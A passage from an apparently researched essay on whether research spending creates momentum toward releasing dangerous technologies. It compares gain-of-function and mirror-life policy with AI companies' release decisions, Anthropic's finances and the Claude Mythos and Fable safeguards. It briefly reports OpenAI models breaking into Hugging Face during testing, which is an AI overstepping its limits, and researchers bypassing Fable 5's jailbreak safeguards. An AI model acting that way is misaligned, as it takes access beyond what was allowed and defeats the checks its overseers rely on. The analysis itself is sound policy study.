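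That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced it and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and ordered a pause on every project on the original list.

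As a result, NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis and reported that NIH had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is an odd target for a policy prompted by fear of pandemics. In a July 2025 letter, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the suspensions were delaying treatments and diagnostic tests and that this research already received close scrutiny.

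The order called for a new policy within 120 days, but the policy took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, lists seven outcomes, including making a biological agent spread more easily, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. It bars federal funding for research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if serious harm to society could follow. Research that might fall under the ban can still get funding if an independent review body recommends it. A scientist whose work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. After a violation, an institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

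The policy is stricter than anything before it, but how strict is unclear. It prohibits the whole category, yet in a footnote it instructs readers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. Lipsitch thinks it could range in practice "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall says the policy aims to chill all research related to infectious disease.

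The same article reports that 40 of the projects suspended in 2025 were still paused in September 2026, so few can have restarted. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promises to lift the suspension once the review body and the agencies' detailed guidance are in place. It gives two deadlines for that guidance, mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance.

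### Harm without a decision to deploy

Deployment is harder to define for an altered virus than for solar geoengineering, because nobody plans to use the virus itself. The research is meant to produce knowledge, and deployment would ordinarily mean using that knowledge to choose vaccine strains or recognize a dangerous virus in a poultry market, uses that almost everyone would welcome.

The feared harms come about in other ways, through accidents or misuse. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told a US Senate committee that biosafety usually means protecting people from pathogens, and biosecurity means protecting pathogens from people who might misuse them. An accident involves no decision to deploy anything. Misuse does, but a criminal or hostile government makes that decision without asking a regulator for permission.

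Accidents of this kind have happened with unaltered viruses. In 2004, workers at a Beijing laboratory caught SARS. The outbreak infected nine people and killed one researcher's mother. It stopped there, but a virus that spread as easily as seasonal flu would have been much harder to contain.

Two estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than three million. In 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance that a laboratory working on a virulent, transmissible flu virus would cause a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% a year. They multiplied this by the possible death toll to get an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year of work in one laboratory. At their rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have roughly a 1% to 10% chance of causing at least one pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with the precautions in his own laboratory, such an accident should happen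 less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how well the precautions work. Serious accidents are too rare for past experience to show which estimate is closer.

This kind of hazard changes the calculation in the invented example about a technology with a harmful version and a good one. With a harm of 30, research was worth 2.24 − 9*q*, where *q* was the chance that somebody would deploy the harmful version. If the research also has a probability *a* of causing a harm of the same size by accident, its value falls to 2.24 − 9*q* − 30*a*. If *a* is above about 7.5%, the research is not worth doing even if *q* is zero. Better decisions about deployment can reduce *q* but not *a*.

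Publication is the closest thing in gain-of-function research to a deployment decision. A separate body can still say no before a paper comes out, but nobody can recall the information afterwards. The dispute over the bird flu papers shows how weak a review at this stage can be. Researchers had already made the viruses, so withholding the details could have reduced the risk of misuse but not the risk of an accident.

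### What the research was for

Defenders of the research say it gives early warning. If scientists know which genetic changes help a bird flu virus spread between mammals, they can look for those changes in samples from farms and hospitals, and governments can start preparing vaccines sooner. The CDC considers such markers when it assesses new flu strains. Even when he announced the 2014 pause for NIH, Collins said the studies helped officials judge which germs might cause a pandemic.

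Critics reply that the warnings are less useful than they sound. The effect of a genetic change depends on the rest of the virus, so a change that matters in one strain may do little in another. Most countries also collect too few samples, too slowly, to catch a dangerous strain before it spreads. Critics think researchers could learn much of the same information from safer work, such as studying single proteins or viruses that cannot reproduce.

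Vaccines are a harder case for both sides. Manufacturers had made H5N1 vaccines before the ferret studies, so those studies were not essential to making one. But some ordinary vaccine work changes how a virus grows, and a broad definition of gain-of-function research can include it. The 2026 policy says that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products, though researchers still have to show that an experiment is permitted. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps "detect, prevent, and treat illness".

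Some defenders also appeal to scientific freedom, arguing that nobody can know in advance which experiments will matter. This is a good reason to be slow to ban research whose only cost is money. It is a weaker reason when an experiment puts strangers at risk. Medical researchers need the consent of the people they experiment on, and nobody can get consent from everyone a pandemic might reach.

Neither side has shown whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Defenders can name ways the research helped disease surveillance, but they cannot point to a pandemic it prevented, partly because a prevented pandemic leaves little evidence. Critics' risk estimates depend on accident rates from laboratories that may have been less careful than those doing gain-of-function research. The decision to suspend tuberculosis research is easier to judge, because stopping that work did obvious harm and did little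 to prevent a pandemic.

### More research, but not more use

The record up to 2018 looks like momentum toward more research. A pause planned for 60 days lasted a year and ended when researchers in the field said it should. The 2014 pause lasted just over three years, and the government exempted almost half of the halted projects during that time. Afterwards it approved work by the two scientists whose experiments had started the dispute. The people who knew the most about the field usually also had grants in it, which is the problem Jamieson described.

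But officials also had reasons unrelated to momentum for restarting the work. Bird flu kept infecting people, and H7N9 appeared within weeks of the end of the first moratorium. Each restart came with tighter rules. Someone who weighed the evidence fairly and thought the research was valuable could have made the same decisions.

The events at NIH in 2025 are more revealing, because insiders and outsiders disagreed about the same projects. The institute's staff wanted to pause fewer of them than Memoli did. This fits the prediction that people inside a program will judge it more favorably. It also fits the simpler explanation that specialists could see most of the tuberculosis work was not very dangerous. Memoli was not neutral either, since he was carrying out a president's order.

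Any momentum did not survive a change in politics. The suspension that began in 2025 has lasted well over a year and covers about twice as many projects as the 2014 pause. The 2026 policy also replaced a list of pathogens with a definition that could apply to any pathogen. The origin of Covid-19 was still unsettled and most of the suspended projects concerned other diseases, so this was not a careful response to new evidence of harm. Like the state bans on solar geoengineering, it shows that governments can stop research, but not that they stop the right research.

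Momentum toward use is much less evident. No government or terrorist group is known to have used a pathogen from these experiments. Fifteen years after the ferret studies, the altered viruses have no customers and no industry built around them. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, so American researchers were not working for an army that wanted the results. Secret weapons programs elsewhere may have learned something from the published papers, but that would be a leak of knowledge, not momentum within the original research program.

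### A warning before the capability existed

In the bird flu dispute, the warnings came after the experiments. Scientists tried to warn earlier about mirror life, which does not exist yet. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems and predators might fail to recognize it, and most antibiotics might not work on it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

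In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), creating them is at least a decade away and would have few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity. Individual mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell.

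Some of the 38 had wanted to build mirror cells. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave researchers a grant, worth $4 million according to Ireland (2026) in *Danger in the mirror*, to "design, construct and safely deploy" them. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay among those who later changed their minds. Scientists turning against their own project because they learned of its dangers is good evidence against the momentum claim, and better evidence than the cancellation of a project that had failed anyway.

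The system as a whole was slower to respond. Ireland notes that scientists warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would have built-in protection against attack from normal life. For the next three decades nobody carried out a thorough risk assessment, and American, Chinese and European funders all supported work in this direction. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report accompanying the 2024 warning predicted that well-intentioned research would probably end in the creation of mirror life unless people raised serious concerns. Each step, such as a better enzyme, would have a legitimate purpose, and together they would bring the final step within reach even if nobody wanted a dangerous organism.

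Since the warning, several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, and the 2026 US policy counts creating mirror organisms as prohibited research. The scientists behind the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make a mirror bacterium, but no government has passed a law against making one. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board found that the ability to make one was still growing.

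The remaining dispute is about where research should stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also be a major step toward a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher quoted by Ireland, would rather nobody built one but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a living or synthetic cell. Some scientists doubt the danger altogether. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington predicts that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and is not convinced by a warning made so far in advance.

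Researchers can investigate part of this disagreement without getting any closer to creating mirror life. Fady's organization wants laboratories to test whether immune systems can detect mirror molecules, which does not require a mirror cell. The results could justify relaxing or tightening the restrictions.

Restraint required giving up little in this case because the promised benefits were small, chemists had another way to make the useful molecules, and no company had a product to sell. Restraint would really be tested if a mirror ribosome became profitable and somebody then discovered that it made the last step easy.

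### How far the comparison with AI goes

The distinction between hazard in research and hazard in use applies to AI. A model can do damage during testing, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face, and a law that applies only when a company deploys a model would come too late to prevent that damage. Publishing a model's weights also resembles publishing a method for altering a virus, since nobody can take either back.

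Letting insiders decide which projects need scrutiny is a problem in AI too. NIH both paid for pathogen research and chose which proposals went to the review panel. An AI company that sets its own danger thresholds and tests its own models has at least as strong an interest in the result. The 2026 policy tries to address this for pathogen research by creating a review body whose members must have no conflicts of interest. The body can audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers say their work is not risky. The guidance was still pending in late November, so there is no evidence yet that this works better.

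Gain-of-function research created no momentum toward use, but that finding applies much less well to AI. Virologists study an altered virus and keep it in a freezer, whereas an AI company trains a model to use it or sell it. The fact that nobody deployed the ferret viruses is therefore almost no evidence of whether a company would hold back a profitable but dangerous model.

Mirror life is also an easier case than frontier AI because "do not build a mirror bacterium" is a fairly clear stopping point. AI models become more capable gradually, and developers usually have to train a model to find out what it can do. Many of the abilities that make a model dangerous, such as skill at finding security flaws, also make it useful.

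Governments would also need different tools for AI. All the US pauses worked mainly by withholding public money, and the 2026 policy states that stopping privately funded pathogen research would take new legislation. Private companies pay for most frontier AI research, so withholding grants would barely affect it. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves countries or organizations of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will convene a group to monitor developments in AI for biology.

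## Does spending on AI research create financial pressure to release models?

Frontier AI developers raise most of their own money and have to earn it back, so a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model may not be able to afford to leave it unused. This could be true for three reasons, which have different implications for how a company treats bad news about its model.

Money already spent on research pushes a company to release a model only if its managers fall for the sunk cost fallacy. A temporary lead over rivals is a sound financial reason to release early, because the company loses sales by waiting. Debts and investors' demands for revenue can force a company to release by a certain date, even if it would rather wait.

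### What a month of delay costs

Suppose a company spends $2 billion to train a model that can earn $500 million a month. Rivals will match the model eight months after training ends, regardless of when the company releases it, and the model will then earn nothing. If the company releases the model at once, it takes in $4 billion and makes a profit of $2 billion. If it waits three months, it takes in $2.5 billion and makes a profit of $500 million. If it waits five months, it takes in $1.5 billion and loses $500 million.

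Each month of delay costs $500 million, whether the model cost $200 million or $10 billion to train. The training cost would matter only to managers who felt they had to recover it. They would become much more reluctant to wait after the fourth month, when the remaining revenue no longer covers the $2 billion, even though the fifth month of delay costs the same as the fourth. The experiments on sunk costs suggest that some people would make this mistake, but companies rarely publish the deliberations that would reveal it.

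A company can ignore sunk costs, respond to evidence of risk, and still release a model too early if it would pay for only part of the harm from an accident. Suppose two more months of testing would reduce the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5%, and the accident would cost the company $4 billion and everyone else $40 billion. Testing would cost the company $1 billion in lost sales and save it an expected $200 million, so the company releases the model. For the company and everyone else together, testing would save an expected $2.2 billion, more than the $1 billion it costs.

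Most of the cost of delay comes from rivals continuing their research. If they had to stop for as long as the company waited, the company would still get its eight months of sales, only later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, putting off $4 billion in sales by one month would cost about $33 million, instead of the $500 million it would cost to wait alone. A company that can't afford to wait alone might therefore be willing to wait if everyone did.

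Debt, by contrast, can put pressure on a company to release a model if the company is short of cash. Suppose the company also owes its suppliers $300 million a month, has $900 million in cash and has no other income. After three months it must release the model, find new money or go bankrupt, and a warning that arrives in the fourth month may come too late. The same debt wouldn't change the decision for a company with plenty of cash, because it owes the money whether it releases the model or not. A company close to bankruptcy may even have a reason to gamble on a dangerous release, because its owners keep the gains if it goes well and have little left to lose if it doesn't.

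### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's finances became public in detail on October 26, 2026, when the company filed the prospectus for its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports these figures, in billions of dollars:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.2 | 16.3 |
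| Operating loss | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Cash flow from operations | −1.5 | 3.9 |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. The charge reflected a rise in the value of its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, as the company itself became more valuable. A similar charge accounted for $34 billion of its $42 billion loss in 2025, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Its operating loss that year was more than $8 billion, according to Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

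Anthropic's contracts for computing power are a larger obligation than its notes. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven contracts worth $630 billion with companies including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of this ($441 billion) and must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. In September, the press reported that an earlier draft of the prospectus put the total at $518 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that all of the company's computing commitments total roughly $800 billion.

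Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the $441 billion equals more than six years of revenue. The company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Tully expected the share sale to raise about $100 billion more, which together would cover about half. Its capital spending had been only $482 million in six months because it mostly rented its computers. Tully reports that it now plans to buy some of the chips itself, which will take far more capital.

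These commitments don't yet force Anthropic to release a model by a particular date. In the second quarter it spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion. Its cash alone would have paid for computing at that rate for more than five years, so it could easily have afforded to hold back one model for a few months. The pressure should grow as payments under the new contracts fall due, especially if sales grow more slowly than the company planned. But the pressure is to raise total revenue, and Anthropic could earn some of that by selling older or safer models.

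Nolan reports a target valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The upper figure is about 30 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, which makes sense only if investors expect sales to rise enormously. Disappointed shareholders can sell, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and to pay staff in shares. But shareholders can't replace the seven founders, who keep control through a special class of shares.

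Other developers are raising money in the same way. SpaceX sold shares in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. A company preparing a share sale has reason to show growth beforehand, but also to avoid a scandal. Anthropic warned investors that staff might leave if they thought it was not living up to its safety mission.

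Safeguards can cost money even after a company has released a model. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. The prospectus also emphasizes competition. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Whatever its debts, the company describes its position much like the one in the example, as a temporary lead.

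### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers disagree about whether such pressures will lead to release. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research or keep them for their own use.

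Of the twenty people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six said it would depend on things like the company's culture or the government's response.

Financial pressure, raised in ten transcripts, was the most common reason for expecting release. Participants pointed out that companies depend on revenue and investors, and some added that no developer can afford to hold back while its competitors sell. A startup founder said that "holding a model back is expensive" and thought that researchers preoccupied with superintelligence forget that their employers "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

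The reasons for keeping a model internal were also largely financial. In 12 transcripts, participants said that releasing a model would help competitors. In ten, they mentioned limited computing power, since a chip that is serving customers can't run experiments. A former researcher at a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. In six transcripts, participants mentioned security, including the risk that others would copy a model's abilities by training on its answers (distillation).

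The pressure to earn a return can favor either releasing a model or keeping it for internal use, depending on whether it is worth more to customers or to its developer. Some participants expected companies to do both, selling weaker versions and keeping the strongest for themselves.

The counts show which arguments people make, but not how common or accurate those arguments are. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited (14%) took part, and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The first author alone sorted the arguments into categories. Anthropic's model Claude sorted the participants into those who expected release and those who didn't, which is a possible conflict of interest because Anthropic is one of the companies under discussion.

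Events since the interviews have so far supported the minority view. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models that do a good deal of the companies' own research work. But outsiders can't tell how many models either company has withheld, and the participants may have had more capable systems in mind.

### When hidden progress makes restraint harder

Keeping an AI model internal for longer can make rivals less willing to be cautious, even though it may look like the cautious choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of two competing firms.

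At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, somewhere between 0 and 1. Nothing goes wrong as long as neither firm's capability is ahead of safety. Once one of them is ahead, a disaster may happen at any time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate

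*e*^(α*A* − β*B*),

where α is larger than β. A firm's own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it by less.

The firms can race, or they can both develop at speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Pacing is safe but slow. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the suitably averaged risk from racing is below this figure, pacing can't last, because either firm does better by racing whatever the other does. If the risk is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last but a permanent race can't, because a firm would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did. Between these two levels, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

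Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, *L*, during which a new model stays hidden inside the firm. The model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. If *g* is 0.5, a lag of six months allows a lead worth three months of work at full speed.

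Fudenberg and Koh's formulas show how a lag in noticing a rival's cheating can undo an agreement to pace. One of their illustrations uses α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. With those values and a constant risk of 0.75 whenever a firm is ahead of safety (all in arbitrary units of time), pacing is worth 0.400 times a firm's starting profit. Breaking the agreement is worth 0.364 if the rival notices immediately, 0.380 if the lag is 0.1 and 0.418 if it is 0.5. Cheating becomes more profitable than pacing at a lag of about 0.27. At a risk of 0.9, the firms can tolerate a lag of about 0.61, because each has more to lose from a race. If the risk is above the upper threshold, they can sustain pacing however long the lag is.

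The prospect of a lead is enough to make the firms in this model race. Neither sunk costs nor debt can explain the race, because development has no direct cost in the model. The firms also respond to danger, but only when it threatens their own profits, as the company in the earlier example did.

The lag delays both earnings and disclosure, and the secrecy is what lets a cheating firm get ahead unnoticed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. A firm could then hold back a model for safety reasons without making its rival suspicious.

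Some of Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions are clearly wrong for current AI. They assume that internal models pose no danger and don't speed up research, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use unreleased models in their work. If an unreleased model helps build the next one, a secret lead should grow faster than Fudenberg and Koh assume, which would make restraint even harder.

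### GPT-2 and the first Claude

Companies have occasionally accepted the cost of holding back a finished model. One of the best-known examples is GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, so it first published only a small version, shared larger ones with selected research partners, and released the rest in stages. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, other researchers had built similar models.

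Financial pressure explains little of OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2. OpenAI gave the model away and had no product that depended on it. It had also learned that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, so releasing it was reasonable.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it, because the company did not want to speed up competition by showing what such a model could do. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

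Anthropic's lead expired, as in the invented example, and Anthropic let that happen. Once rivals had released comparable models, holding Claude back no longer prevented the race Anthropic had worried about, but it still lost the company customers. The reason for caution disappeared even though nobody had found the model to be safer. The case shows that a company can give up a commercial advantage, but that restraint by one company may achieve only a delay. Anthropic was then a young company with few obligations, so its decision is weak evidence of what it would do with $441 billion of contracts it can't cancel.

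### Claude Mythos Preview

A better test came in 2026, when Anthropic had large revenues and was preparing to sell shares. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, early signs of the model's abilities worried the company enough to arrange its first 24-hour review before staff could use a model widely. Internal use began on February 24. In testing, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them, without human help.

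On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, though its formal safety policy did not require this, according to a footnote in the system card. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the company gave access for defensive security work to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use, so it was not earning much from them at first. By early June it had expanded the program to roughly 200 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

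Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to any paying customer. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but separate AI systems detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic said these safeguards were now strong enough for general release. In more than 1,000 hours of attempts, outsiders competing for a reward had found no universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around all the safeguards, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress toward one in a brief test.

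It is hard to say whether better safeguards or commercial pressure ended the restriction. One reason to credit the safeguards is that Anthropic had named its condition in advance. In its April announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted at the time, Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. A company that sets a condition, works to meet it and then releases a modified product is doing roughly what critics of momentum would want.

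But Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the condition, and it had a lot of money at stake. It had confidentially submitted its draft prospectus on June 1, and Fortune (2026) noted that the release came just over a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's Opus models. Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if that meant blocking some harmless requests. If the company was in a hurry, it made its safeguards broader so it could release sooner, though a few more months of testing might have shown whether they worked.

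Three days after the release, the US government banned foreign nationals from using either model. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the order came after officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The ban would have applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company suspended access for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

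Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. According to 9to5Mac, the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report malicious activity. Bove suggests that the planned share sale gave Anthropic a reason to resolve its dispute with the government, since investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products at any time. If he is right, the need for investors' money encouraged caution in this case.

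Anthropic voluntarily held back Mythos Preview in April, but in June it reportedly withdrew Fable only when ordered to. By then Fable had paying customers, who would notice if it disappeared. This fits Arthur's account of lock-in, in which adoption, rather than research, makes a technology hard to abandon. Alternatively, Anthropic may have thought the bypass was minor. One reported refusal is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

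Commercial pressure is easier to see in how the safeguards changed afterward. By September, Anthropic was trying to relax some of them because customers complained that the models refused too often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It had also required business customers to let it store their data for 30 days to look for misuse, and it introduced a system that would monitor them without this requirement. Mowshowitz lists the storage rule among the reasons for slower growth in the third quarter. Anthropic had said at the launch that it would narrow safeguards that blocked too much, so the changes may have removed restrictions that prevented no harm. Still, customers are much more likely to complain when a company blocks harmless requests than when it allows dangerous ones.

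Anthropic has kept its restriction on the unguarded version. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that only vetted security teams and life scientists can use, while everyone else gets Fable. In November, seven months after the original announcement, the company was still giving up any revenue it could have earned by selling the full model to everyone. It gave up less than the invented company did, because fewer than 5% of sessions with Fable 5 triggered the safeguards. Anthropic could therefore sell most of what the model could do and withhold the part that worried it, which wouldn't be possible with a technology whose danger can't be separated from its usefulness.

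Anthropic could also afford to hold back Mythos Preview. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, although its best model was unavailable to the public for most of that time. It might have earned more by releasing the model in April, but the delay did not endanger the company. Fortune reported the model's existence in March after a leak, and Anthropic described it publicly six weeks after internal use began. Rivals therefore knew about Mythos long before the public could use it. Fudenberg and Koh's argument supports this combination of disclosure and delay.

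As with the canceled government programs, three cases can't show how common restraint is. The record leaves out models that companies quietly abandoned and models they released despite doubts. Governments have begun to affect how much companies lose by waiting. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company loses less by accepting a restriction when a rival faces the same one.

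### Does release pay for research instead?

Companies that spend heavily on research also release many models, but this could be because releases pay for research. Anthropic's accounts support this explanation. Its second-quarter sales were about twice its computing costs. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion from investors since its founding and still has $131 billion on hand, so customers must have paid for most of its spending, including the research behind its newer models.

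A popular model brings in money, the company spends some of it on research, and the research budget rises after the release. Someone who saw only the annual totals could easily conclude that the research spending had led to the release. This weakens any argument that infers pressure to release models directly from high research spending.

But the two explanations are compatible, and together they describe a loop. Revenue from one model lets a company sign contracts for the computers that will train the next, and the company must then earn more to pay for them. Investors provide money because they expect future sales, so even funding raised before a release depends on the expectation of one. Permission to do research is only one part of this loop. If a law allowed research but credibly prevented the release of dangerous models, investors would have less reason to fund models they expected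 it to cover, and some of the research would probably never happen.

A company may also recover its spending without releasing anything, as many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected. In the invented example, suppose the model would save the company $600 million a month if the company used all of its computers for internal research. Selling access would bring in only $500 million, so the company would do better to keep the model to itself. The competition for computers is real. In June, Anthropic had so little spare capacity that it planned to remove Fable 5 from its ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and charge separately for its use.

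Using a model internally to speed up research may make a company far more valuable, but the company can't pay this month's computing bill with that value unless investors are willing to lend against future sales. A large company with profitable businesses outside AI could keep a model internal for much longer than one that depends on selling access.

Internal use is also deployment, which matters for the claim that research creates momentum toward deployment. A company that makes more money by using a model than by selling it is under little pressure to release it but considerable pressure to use it. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview after a one-day review, 15 weeks before the public could use a model of its class.

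## Do AI institutions and public language add to the pressure?

Institutions and public language could also make it harder for a company or a country to stop pursuing frontier AI, even if nobody needed the revenue.

### How governments could lose the option to stop

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided that they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. He imagines an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain size, puts large groups of AI chips under monitoring, and restricts research that would undermine the ban. He then lists 15 developments that could make such an agreement impractical and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He doesn't sort them by stage, but eight have a fairly clear starting point:

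| Development | Where it starts | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods that need less computing power | Research | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Entirely new approaches to building AI | Research | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Creation of a catastrophically dangerous model | Research | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Training spread across many small sites | Research | Difficult to reverse |
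| Release or theft of a dangerous model's weights | Release or theft | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Release of a model that can run and copy itself | Release | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Public dependence on AI and support for it | Use | Difficult to reverse |
| Political influence of AI companies | Research and sales | Reversible |

Most of the others concern the control of chips, enforcement and relations between countries.

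Better training methods can spread without pressure from careers or lobbying. Barnett cites estimates that such methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, the same job would take about 1,200 chips after four years at the low rate, or about 28 after two years at the high rate. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips in it, but not every room with 28. This can happen without anyone releasing or using a model, as long as researchers find better methods and let them spread.

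Barnett similarly argues that a company could not prove to a rival country that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, because training leaves copies of the weights on many machines. A surviving copy would be easy to use, because a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

Unlike the momentum Jamieson described, this kind doesn't require anyone to judge the evidence badly. Everyone could accept proof of harm, but too late to act on it. But Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, which was Walton's complaint about slippery slope arguments in general. The ratings are also one researcher's judgments rather than measurements.

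Barnett rates the pressures from people and institutions as milder. He expects AI to become part of business, the military and daily life, which would make the losses from restraint easier to see than the risks of continuing. He argues that the people who lead AI companies tend to be those who believe in the technology, and that they expect enormous personal rewards from it. Their companies already lobby against regulation, and one apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. Governments could add to the problem by stockpiling chips before a ban or keeping foreign inspectors out of military data centers.

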